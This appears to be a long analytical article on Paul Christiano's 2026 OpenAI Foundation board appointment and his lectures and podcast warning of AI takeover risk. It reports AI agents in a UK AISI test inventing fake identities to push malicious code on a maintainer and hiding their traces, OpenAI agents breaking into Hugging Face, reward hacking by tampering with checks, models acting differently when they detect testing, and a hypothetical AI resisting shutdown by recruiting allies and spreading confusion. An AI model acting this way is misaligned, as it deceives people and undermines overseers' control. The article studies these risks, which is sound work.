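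The announcement did not include the warning. It briefly quoted Christiano as saying that capabilities had advanced very rapidly, that alignment was still a difficult technical problem, and that the SSC's responsibility was therefore "more important and more challenging than ever". He gave no estimates there and didn't suggest that OpenAI was off track. Axios reported the appointment with this milder quotation and Taylor's praise. Anyone who read only those accounts would not have learned that Christiano saw a 15% risk of losing control of AI within three years.

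OpenAI must have expected Christiano's views, since his 2023 estimates were well known. It could have given the second Foundation-only seat it had promised the attorneys general to an easier candidate, such as an executive from another industry. Choosing Christiano is some evidence that the Foundation wanted a director who would press it on alignment. A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI needed his reputation, because its agents had just escaped from a test and state attorneys general were asking questions. The announcement is consistent with both motives.

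If Christiano's colleagues ever tired of his warnings, the wording of the announcement would make it hard for them to claim that he was too worried to be a suitable director, because the Foundation had recruited him partly because he was worried. But the announcement was about oversight inside the organisation and gave no indication that the Foundation wanted a director who would take his concerns to the public. A colleague could therefore consistently welcome his challenges in committee and object to him making the same arguments on a podcast.

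### The conflict with his government post

The appointment put Christiano on both sides of the relationship between OpenAI and CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When he joined CAISI's predecessor as head of AI safety, NIST said he would design and conduct its tests of the most advanced models, and advise on how to run such tests and reduce the risks they revealed.

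Someone who does that work has to be willing to find that an OpenAI model is dangerous, but an OpenAI Foundation director owes loyalty to a charity whose wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. A government evaluator may also see other companies' unreleased models and learn what they can do. A competitor might reasonably refuse to show its unreleased models to someone who helps oversee OpenAI.

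The OpenAI Foundation addressed both problems with Christiano's recusal, which it announced in a footnote. The law may have required the part that concerns OpenAI. A federal criminal statute generally forbids executive branch employees, including many part-time advisers, to work on a specific matter that affects the finances of an organisation where they serve as a director. The promise to stay out of every company's evaluations also protects OpenAI's rivals.

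The drawback is that the government can no longer use Christiano for the work it originally hired him to do. Before he entered government, he launched one of the leading efforts to test advanced models independently, which became METR. Few people have comparable experience, and CAISI lost access to his when he believed the risk was becoming acute. The loss would have been greater if he had still been running the tests, but his role as an AI safety adviser is narrow because he can't discuss any model's test results.

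He could still advise on general standards and ways to reduce risk, where the recusal is hard to apply. If CAISI drafted guidance on how developers should contain AI agents during tests, for example, it would affect OpenAI as much as any other developer, and the Hugging Face attack would be an obvious reason for writing it. Treating such guidance as an OpenAI-related matter would leave Christiano very little to advise on, but otherwise he could help write recommendations for a company he also helps govern. The Foundation did not explain what counts as an OpenAI-related matter. It also did not mention any recusal at OpenAI, such as when the SSC discusses what CAISI has found in an OpenAI model.

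Christiano had handled an earlier conflict, involving Anthropic, more simply. He had once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, and had served on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose its directors. According to Financial News, he left the trust when he joined the government in 2024, before testing models for it. In 2026 he kept a government role, with restrictions, while joining the board that controls OpenAI.

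The appointment also drew a broader criticism, that AI companies hire officials to gain influence over regulation. Financial News listed several other recent moves. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026, and Anthropic had made Chris Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff, a director in February. Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of a British government research agency two days before Christiano's appointment and joined Anthropic. Christiano fits this pattern imperfectly, because his recusal keeps him away from the government decisions about OpenAI that matter most to the company, and he believes that AI developers need more restraint. But officials who see former colleagues move to AI companies may think about their own next job, whatever those colleagues believe.

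It isn't publicly clear whether Christiano was still a government adviser when he gave his warnings in November, and even the September accounts of his role differ. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI, while Axios wrote that he "served as" one. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but was still a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. Since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, the newspaper may have meant that he had given up his leading role there and stayed on as an adviser. The Foundation's version is the most convincing for September, because a promise of future recusal makes sense only if he was keeping the post.

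There is only weak evidence on whether Christiano still advised CAISI in November. In *Paul Christiano*, the November 16 podcast interview in which Christiano repeated his warning, Patel (2026) introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center and a recent addition to OpenAI's board. Patel described the government safety job as a past one and mentioned no current advisory role. But hosts often shorten a guest's list of titles, and Christiano was no longer head of AI safety by then, so the description was accurate whether or not he still advised CAISI. If he did, his claim to be speaking as a private citizen applied to that government role as well as to his seat at OpenAI.

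### The argument over joining

Many AI safety researchers thought the appointment was a mistake. One of the sharpest critics on LessWrong, a researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned in response from Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. The researcher wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to "behave in low-integrity ways".

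The critic believed that AI companies had captured much of the safety field over the previous decade, and that researchers could undo this only if they were willing to describe plainly what those companies were doing. The critic took Christiano's association with OpenAI as a commitment not to speak plainly in this way, and brought up Constellation because they considered his worldview the biggest single influence on the centre's strategy.

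The record since then only partly supports that prediction. Christiano has kept warning about the danger of AI. He wrote on his first day that OpenAI was not on track, and in November he more than doubled his estimate for the coming year. But the critic was asking for candour about AI companies, and a director can be frank about AI in general while saying little about particular decisions at his own company. In his September statement, Christiano did not discuss the staff who let the cyber tests continue after an alarm in June, or the monitors that OpenAI had not run. He may have raised both in private, but the public can't tell, which is part of the critic's complaint.

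Christiano's defenders replied by arguing for a division of labour. One thought it reasonable for some people to "talk sense" to influential organisations from the inside and say less in public, while others stay independent and speak freely. On this view, most of the loss had already happened, because Christiano had largely stopped commenting in public around the time he entered government. Another reader asked why people should have to choose between influence on the inside and speaking freely. This reader often wondered what Christiano would think of a new development, and could not find a good substitute who wrote as much.

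One commenter took a middle position, objecting to any technical work for OpenAI as unethical because the company would use it to build more capable models. Christiano's career offers some support for this, since reinforcement learning from human feedback came out of alignment research and helped make ChatGPT a commercial product. A seat on the safety committee does not have that drawback, and the commenter called the role defensible. The commenter also trusted Christiano to leave, and to say publicly why, if he found he could do no good there.

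Much therefore depends on whether the SSC is effective. Critics of the restructuring had warned in 2025 that the committee had great power on paper, but that its four part-time directors would face heavy commercial pressure not to use it. In September a reader asked Christiano whether he had reason to believe that the committee and the board would be a meaningful check in practice. Another was surprised that the SSC could delay a release and thought this reflected well on OpenAI's governance, but said that most of the extinction risk comes from training models and running them internally. Others asked what would get done now that he had joined, whether the nonprofit could employ its own safety researchers, and how his appointment would help bring about a global pause.

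Christiano's technical expertise is another argument for his joining, and it gets too little attention. The Foundation had to fill the seat by late October, so another director would have taken it if he had declined. Before he arrived, Kolter was the only member of the SSC who did AI research for a living. A second member who can read a technical report and notice what is missing should make the committee better at its work, even if he loses every vote.

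OpenAI also benefits from the appointment, even if no one listens to Christiano. He wrote that joining was not an endorsement, but on the same day the Foundation cited his career as a reason to believe its governance was stronger. He can't stop the company from using his name this way while he stays on the board. The case for joining is therefore strongest if he can get decisions changed and would resign publicly if he found he couldn't.

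The dispute also added to an older quarrel between two overlapping communities that worry about AI. One participant complained that Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Richard Ngo had begun condemning "the EAs" as a group. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members have favored working with AI companies. The participant said some of the attacks gave few specific examples and did not address the real difficulty, which is that staying fully outspoken can conflict with gaining inside knowledge.

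### Writing as a director

Christiano was open about part of this difficulty. He added notes on public communication for LessWrong's readers, who understood from them that he had softened the tone of his statement because he was a director.

A commenter named Ben found this funny. Newspapers had just put stories about AI systems committing crimes on their front pages, and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. In Ben's view, Christiano had built his career partly on writing that was respectable and never alarming, and had chosen this moment to soften it further. Others disagreed. They thought he had countered Yudkowsky's pessimism among safety researchers, but not efforts to alert the wider public.

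The more useful reply was that Christiano's open admission that he softens his wording helps readers interpret it, since they can assume his private view is harsher. One commenter still found the statement stark compared with Christiano's earlier writing, and suggested that the immediacy of the risk had made it harsher while his new position had made it milder. That seems right, although readers have to guess how much he held back. Readers can allow for a director's gentle wording if they know about it, but they can't supply a fact he left out.

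### The 2021 non-disparagement agreement

The commenter who trusted Christiano to speak out became less sure after Ben brought up an old OpenAI non-disparagement agreement. For years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes the clause, which barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way likely to harm the company's reputation. Employees also could not acknowledge that the promise existed, and those who refused to sign or broke it risked losing OpenAI shares they had already earned. Christiano left in 2021 and had never said publicly whether he signed.

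Christiano confirmed on LessWrong that he had signed the standard agreement and had not addressed it in public before. His reply included a timeline and an analysis of why this had happened. He said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and owned none now. Another reader cited a summary that included a further promise by signatories not to interfere in OpenAI's relations with employees, suppliers and investors. Christiano accepted that this was the agreement he had signed but rejected the summary's "legal or practical analysis". The commenter who had begun to doubt him found his explanation "pretty reasonable".

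The agreement mattered publicly because of Christiano's next job. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised particular concern about people who had signed such terms and then moved into AI policy or model testing, since the public relies on them to say when a company's product is unsafe. Christiano went on to lead that kind of work for the US government. He started in the spring of 2024, about a month before public pressure led OpenAI to promise to release former employees from one-sided agreements like his. He may therefore have begun the job while still formally bound not to disparage a company whose models he might have to test. By then he had no shares for OpenAI to take away as punishment, but the company could in theory have sued him.

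His silence is some evidence about how readily he would speak out against OpenAI. The agreement explains his silence until 2024, because admitting that he had signed would have been a breach. The secrecy requirement does not explain his silence after OpenAI's promise if the company released him, as it did most others. His government post may have made him reluctant to comment on a developer, but he could have disclosed the agreement without criticising anyone. Signing, however, was the normal choice. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed only seven people who had publicly reported that the terms did not bind them. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign the agreement.

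The old promise probably has little legal force now. His duty of confidentiality as a director restricts him more, because it covers the information the public would most need if he resigned in protest.

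## The Toronto lectures of 9 to 11 November 2026

Two months after his September statement, Christiano took his warning to a general audience in Toronto. He gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, on three consecutive evenings at the John W. H. Bassett Theatre and online. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists alignment as the subject for Monday, human control of self-improving AI for Tuesday, and governance for Wednesday. Hinton co-founded the foundation, and the committee that nominates its lecturers also includes Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI. The invitation therefore came from people who already take these risks seriously.

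### Monday: the three-year warning

Christiano began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, as people do now. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wanted to stop those systems, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

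This definition depends on who holds power, so a takeover could happen without anyone dying and without an AI system being conscious or malicious. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if the survivors couldn't keep the environment habitable. Even if everyone lived, he said, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination. The comparison with the military also makes the definition hard to meet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came nowhere near meeting it, because OpenAI could still switch them off.

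In the only numerical estimate that journalists quoted from the lecture, Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that he did not expect them to go that fast. He also hoped governments would slow development, but said the risk would be exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

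Christiano thought much of the danger lay towards the end of the three years, but he also saw some in the next six to 12 months. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quoted him as calling the last three to six months "extremely alarming" for people who follow the field closely. He thought those people had seen roughly what they might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. The table sets out his claims with their periods and conditions.

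| Claim | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of a takeover is "high" | Three years | None stated |
| A takeover is "something like a coin flip" | Three years | Companies develop AI as fast as they can |
| The risk is still "exceptionally high" | Three years | Realistic policy responses |
| There is "meaningful risk" | Six to 12 months | None stated |
| An AI accident is the likeliest cause of death for most people in the room | Presumably their lifetimes | None stated |

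The coin-flip odds for an all-out race don't contradict the 15% over three years that Christiano gave in September, because the 15% already allowed for people slowing down. If he still believed the 15% and thought slower development carried no risk, he would have to put the chance of an all-out race at 30%. If slower development carried a 10% risk, the chance of a race would have to be about 12.5%. Since he called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies, either he considered an all-out race unlikely or his overall estimate had risen. The second explanation fits better with his one-year estimate, which rose from 4% in September to the 10% that Constantin reported a week after the lecture.

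His remark about how the audience would die also implies a high estimate. Heart disease and cancer each cause roughly a fifth of deaths in the United States, so an AI accident would need more than about a one-in-five chance of killing a typical listener. A 15% risk of takeover, in which death is likely but not certain, is too low. He must have been including later years or assuming a larger risk than he had published.

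Wilkins wrongly quoted Christiano as telling the audience that there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally. The words come from a post on X by Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Dellinger had quoted the post, correctly attributed, in an article about the lecture. Wilkins cited that article four days later and probably confused the two men's words. Wilkins also applied the coin flip to "the next year or so" instead of three years.

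Shlegeris's estimate also covered more than a takeover. It included people being dead or enslaved, and collateral damage such as the release of bioweapons or the start of major wars, so a failed attempt by AI systems to seize power could count. His definition was also slightly narrower in one way, because a bloodless takeover that left daily life undisturbed for a while would meet Christiano's definition but not Shlegeris's.

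### From reward to takeover

Hinton introduced Christiano by admitting that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good for neural networks to become smarter than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He said the central difficulty is that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both men regard RLHF, the training method Christiano helped to invent, as a temporary fix. It gives an AI system a reason to score highly, but not necessarily a reason to help people.

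The argument from there to a takeover starts with the gap between a score and what the developer wants. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software and scores it by how many automatic checks the repaired program passes. The agent can raise its score by repairing the program or by tampering with the checks, and training strengthens whatever works. If staff notice the tampering and penalise it, open tampering becomes less common. But hidden tampering still scores well, so the penalty may teach the agent to hide it.

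On most tasks, an agent that aims to do the job properly behaves the same way as one that aims only for a high score. When cheating would succeed, the second agent cheats and scores higher, so training favors it unless the developer catches nearly every cheat.

Power matters to the argument because almost any long task is easier with more computing resources, more accounts and fewer interruptions. People can interrupt an agent, lower its score or switch it off, so they are a possible obstacle. The agent can benefit from getting around them even if it doesn't dislike them or value its own survival.

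Whether an AI agent tries to escape human control on a large scale depends on its abilities. A weak agent that tried would usually get caught, so training would discourage the attempt. An agent much more capable than its overseers might succeed, after which nobody could correct it. Its earlier good behavior would be poor evidence of its goals, since behaving well was also the best way to score highly while people could still catch it. Hinton compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

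Good evidence supports the early steps of Christiano's argument. AI agents do cheat, and OpenAI's training had rewarded an agent for copying a program it was supposed to recreate. The later steps are more speculative. Training might give an agent a collection of separate habits, many of them good, instead of a single drive to raise its score. An agent that cheats on a test may also have no goals that last beyond the test. Christiano is right about takeover only if cheating develops into goals that persist across tasks and are strong enough for an agent to fight people for control.

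### The UK AI Security Institute case

Christiano supported the argument by citing an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. As Field quoted him, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had met "humans as an obstacle" and considered whether it could lie to them or create "sock puppets" (fake accounts) to pressure them.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. Staff gave each agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions: 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of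 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

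Field wrote that the Claude agent created a second agent to pose as a user, and that it hacked the maintainer's email. AISI described fake identities but mentioned neither a second agent nor a hacked email account.

AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. The behavior began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

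The test conditions made misbehaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. It had also made errors in some of the instructions, so in a number of runs the challenge appeared impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people online. But agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sufficient to solve the challenge properly.

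The case is good evidence for the middle part of Christiano's argument. The agent treated a person as an obstacle, lied, gathered accounts and hid what it had done, which is a small version of the behavior he fears from more capable systems. AISI had never asked for deception, and concluded that it emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

The case does not show that an agent wanted power for its own sake, or had any goal beyond solving the challenge. AISI did not establish that training for reward caused the behavior. A model that had learned from human text how hackers deceive people might have done much the same. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

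It is also unclear whether the agent thought any of it was real. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined this for AISI by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

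These findings make it less plausible that the agent was simply confused, though they don't show that it meant to hurt anyone. They also point to a problem for monitoring, since software that reads a model's reasoning may find a harmless-sounding explanation for a harmful act. AISI (2026) treats the incident as an alignment failure on the grounds that an aligned model should respect the limits it is given. Christiano needs stronger evidence than that, because a model can ignore limits without having lasting goals of its own.

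The best reply to Christiano is that developers can treat all this as a defect and train it away, and there is some evidence that they can. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with a newer model, Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor. If later models keep improving at that rate, safety might keep pace with ability.

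Christiano accepts part of this. A week after the lectures he told Patel that correcting cheats and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In Toronto he had also given a reason to distrust improving test results. AI systems can realise that someone is testing them, he said, and they already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. The drop from 80% to 30% could therefore mean that Mythos 5.1 is better behaved than Mythos 5, or that it is better at recognising a test.

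He allows that better training might work. Several methods together might succeed where each alone would probably fail, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution during an intelligence explosion. But that hope is a weak reason to go ahead quickly, because to make later systems trustworthy, people would be relying on systems they could not yet fully trust.

### Tuesday: resisting a shutdown

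*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that on Tuesday Christiano explained why it might be difficult to prevent a takeover by switching AI systems off. He said a system trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies, or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government took dramatic action to regain control, the system could spread confusion, and ordinary people might not know whether the problem was AI itself, or a government or technology companies abusing it.

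This scenario is plausible partly because people already have grounds to worry about governments and companies misusing AI. A system would only need to make such misuse seem a better explanation than its own behavior. People might then argue about who was responsible while the system kept running.

This scenario is still hypothetical. An AI system that openly recruited people might unite governments against it, which would control its power supply. The fake identities in AISI's test are the closest real example, and they failed because one maintainer was careful. Christiano would presumably answer that a superhuman system would be much more persuasive. That is true by definition, but it leaves open how soon such a system will exist.

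### Wednesday: slowing down now

The last lecture was about governance, and Christiano mainly proposed slowing AI progress immediately. (Gibbs dates these remarks to Wednesday, but an earlier Newsweek article by Gibbs put the opening lecture a day late, so some may be from Tuesday.) He saw a reasonable chance that, within a year or two, AI progress would look risky enough for developers to want to slow it, but he was not confident that they could. He described a scenario in which AI went from having fairly moderate effects to being "superhuman" in just a few months, which would leave very little time to agree on rules or find out whether rivals were following them.

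From this he concluded that "our brakes" may already be too weak, and that developers should probably slow down until they have "the infrastructure to slow down later". His case for a pause depends only on the danger arriving faster than anyone could respond to it, while the usual case depends on today's models being too dangerous to run. His doubts about testing strengthen his case, because if models behave well when they notice a test, developers may not get a clear warning to slow down.

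Christiano described the slowdown as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while people develop better safeguards. That would let companies keep selling and using the models they already have. They might still speed up their research by running more copies of those models, so a rule about training alone might not prevent the intelligence explosion that worries him.

In Christiano's account, competition is the main obstacle. He said companies keep going even after they recognise a problem because they think "if I don't do this, someone else will", and he warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety. He was particularly worried that important AI technology would reach an adversary of the United States before the US government decided that development had become unsafe. Policymakers would then have to choose between continuing with something they considered dangerous and stopping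 while another country carried on. He called this one of the most likely routes to "an extremely bad situation".

Supporters of faster development use the same rivalry to argue against any pause, because a country that stops may lose its lead. Christiano answers that if the US will want to slow down at some point, it is better to do so before an adversary has the technology than after. This works if American developers are well ahead and can protect what they have. If their rivals are close behind, or can already steal their methods, slowing down now could bring about the dilemma he wants to avoid. His proposal therefore depends heavily on better security, which he discussed in more detail on the podcast a week later.

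It also leaves open when a slowdown should end. "Until we actually have the infrastructure" is a sensible condition in principle, but someone would have to decide which safeguards count and whether they work. Companies with a commercial interest in resuming would probably set a lower standard than Christiano, and they would have most of the relevant evidence.

### OpenAI on stage

Gibbs, Dellinger and Field do not quote Christiano mentioning his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board. They reported only selected passages from three evenings, so he may have mentioned it. The AI Safety Foundation billed him as founder and executive director of the Alignment Research Center. Field labelled his quotations "formerly of OpenAI", which is true of his old job but omits his current role.

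The same three journalists do not quote Christiano criticizing OpenAI by name in the lectures. The criticism that Gibbs quotes comes from Christiano's September statement. But Christiano did discuss the company's worst incident, the Hugging Face attack, in Toronto. Gibbs reported that he did so on the opening night, when the panel included Colin Raffel, a University of Toronto professor and Hugging Face researcher. OpenAI had itself described its models' actions in that attack as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", so Christiano could discuss them without revealing anything confidential.

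Christiano told the sock puppet story about a competitor's model, Mythos 5. This was reasonable, because Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the misbehavior AISI found, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also broken the limits of the same test.

Christiano's remark about GPT-7 came closest to a public disagreement with OpenAI. He used "GPT-7" as shorthand for larger models in general, but GPT is OpenAI's name for its own models. He was therefore telling an audience, while a member of OpenAI's safety committee, that OpenAI should not, for now, train a model it would presumably like to build.

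## The podcast interview of 16 November 2026

A week after the Toronto lectures, Christiano gave a 99-minute interview to the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how likely AI systems were to take over within the next six to 12 months. Christiano answered that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

He also said that if developers don't slow down, the risk of a takeover within a year would be significantly more than 10%, and there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He thought a company that reached superintelligence through a rapid intelligence explosion would quite likely lose control of its systems along the way.

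Christiano also made a more specific demand in the interview than he had in the lectures. He said AI developers should stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft.

### How AI research could speed itself up

In September, Christiano had described a loop in which automated researchers find better methods, which then yield more and better automated researchers. On the podcast, he called this loop his main worry for the very short term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as expecting automation to bring "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor" in AI research.

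Suppose a company runs 100,000 automated researchers on a fixed number of chips, and one of them finds a way to get the same performance from half the computing power. The company can then run 200,000 researchers on the same chips, an immediate increase in staff that a human laboratory doesn't get from a discovery. If the discovery also makes each automated researcher more capable, the gain is larger.

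Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The interview transcript links Christiano's remark to an article by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Researchers in this field often describe the question with a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when researchers double the total effort they have put in so far. In a simple model with a fixed stock of chips, an r of 2 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. With an r of 1, every doubling takes the same time. With an r of one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down.

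This model gives a rough test of Christiano's September claim that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since the Transformer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, efficiency doubles 13 or 14 times in nine years. To fit those doublings into six months with an r of 2, automated researchers would have to achieve the first in under two months, more than four times as fast as people did. With an r of 1, they would need a doubling about every two weeks from the start. The claim therefore requires both a big initial boost from automation and good returns on research. A company with hundreds of thousands of automated researchers might get the boost, but nobody has measured r well enough to be confident about the returns.

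Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company has ten times as many automated researchers but the same number of chips for experiments, each researcher gets a tenth as many. They could make up for some of the shortage by choosing experiments better, making fewer mistakes and testing ideas on small models. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and a company may find this out only by training a large model.

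### The evidence for and against a fast start

Christiano told Patel that he had been thinking about the situation, especially over the previous few weeks. According to Constantin, he cited hundreds of mathematics results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and a METR finding about Anthropic.

The mathematical results matter because AI research also needs new ideas and long chains of reasoning, and the results show that AI systems can now produce both. But mathematics is unusually easy to check. A proof is either valid or not, so a developer can train a model on millions of problems and reward it only for correct answers. Some AI research is similarly easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Finding out whether a research direction is worth a month of a company's computing power is slow and expensive. Patel discussed whether AI research is easy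 enough to check for the loop to start in an earlier interview with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

METR's finding is more direct evidence because it concerns AI research itself. On 5 November, four days before the first lecture, the nonprofit published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

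If that is right, the feedback loop has begun at one company. But good research tools could double the pace of progress once and leave it at the new level, while an intelligence explosion requires each generation of models to raise the pace again. METR measured well-specified tasks, which AI handles best. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the estimate depends on it.

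As counter-evidence, Patel told Christiano that revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found that progress had doubled. If models were becoming more useful that quickly, customers should be spending much more on them. Slowing revenue growth is better evidence about the economy than about the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because a company that uses its best models for its own research earns nothing from them directly, and other businesses may take years to reorganise their work around a new model.

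A more serious doubt concerns the models' ability to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) wrote that he had argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits their productivity. A new employee improves over months on the job by noticing mistakes and picking up how colleagues work. A model that can't do this as well may complete many separate research tasks without becoming as good as an experienced researcher. In the interview, Patel and Christiano discussed how AI systems might acquire such abilities. Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have enough of the right skills that people would have little chance of competing with it. After years of scepticism about rapid self-improvement, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

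Rising investment might also explain much of the recent progress. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, cites a chart by Séb Krier in which AI progress stops looking exponential after adjusting for rising investment. On this view, progress will slow when spending does. But if AI has only recently begun to help with research, the effect would barely show in a chart covering several years, so Krier's chart is compatible with METR's evidence.

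Ege Erdil gives much lower odds than Christiano. Patel (2026) hosted him in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, eleven days after the Christiano interview. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Spread evenly over the 25 months that remained, his 20% comes to about 10% a year, less than a third of Christiano's figure for superintelligence. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, gives more than 50% for the same period and expects superintelligence in 2027.

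Christiano's estimate is well above Erdil's, but he is not the most alarmed person in the debate. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even the lower estimate was high enough that society needs a plan. A reader who prefers Erdil's estimate can reasonably doubt Christiano's deadline but still has reason to care about OpenAI's security and safeguards.

### From fast research to a takeover

Christiano also described a takeover scenario, which the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. AI agents working inside a company gain effective control of it and copy themselves out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Häggström reported that Christiano considered this plausible within six to 12 months, while stressing how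 uncertain the timing was.

The early part of this has a precedent, since the agents in that incident also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Their aims were much narrower than taking over OpenAI, but they got into places that a group with larger aims would need to reach.

The later steps depend on computing power. Advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, most of which are in data centres that people own and can switch off. To run billions of copies, escaped agents would need to keep using those data centres, since stolen laptops wouldn't be enough. They would have to avoid the owners' notice, persuade them, or make a shutdown too damaging. The most dangerous moment may therefore come while the agents are still inside the company, where they already have the chips and a legitimate reason to use them.

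Christiano told Patel that developers' risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect when things were starting to go wrong and respond well. OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May and June supports his view, since staff saw agents break the rules of a test and let testing continue.

### Comparing the estimates

By mid-November Christiano had given estimates for three events (loss of control, AI takeover and superintelligence) over two periods and under several conditions. The table lists them, and its last column gives the constant yearly risk that would produce each estimate.

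| Date | Event | Estimate | Period | Condition | Constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Loss of control | 4% | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September | Loss of control | 15% | Three years | All things considered | About 5% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" | Three years | Developers go as fast as they can, in the easiest way | About 21% |
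| 16 November | AI takeover | About 10% | One year | None stated | About 10% |
| 16 November | AI takeover | Significantly more than 10% | One year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that slow them much | More than 10% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | About one in three | One year | Developers do not slow down | About 33% |

A 15% risk over three years leaves an 85% chance that people are still in control at the end. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through each year is the cube root of 0.85, or about 0.947, so the yearly risk is about 5%. For the coin flip, the cube root of 0.5 is about 0.794, so the yearly risk is about 21%. Dividing 50% by three gives only 17%, which is too low because people can lose control in the third year only if they still have it after the second.

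The 15% was an overall estimate and the coin flip assumed a race, so the difference between 5% and 21% doesn't mean that Christiano's estimate quadrupled in two months.

An overall estimate is an average of the risks in different possible futures, weighted by how likely each future is:

overall risk = (chance of a race × risk in a race) + (chance of a slowdown × risk in a slowdown)

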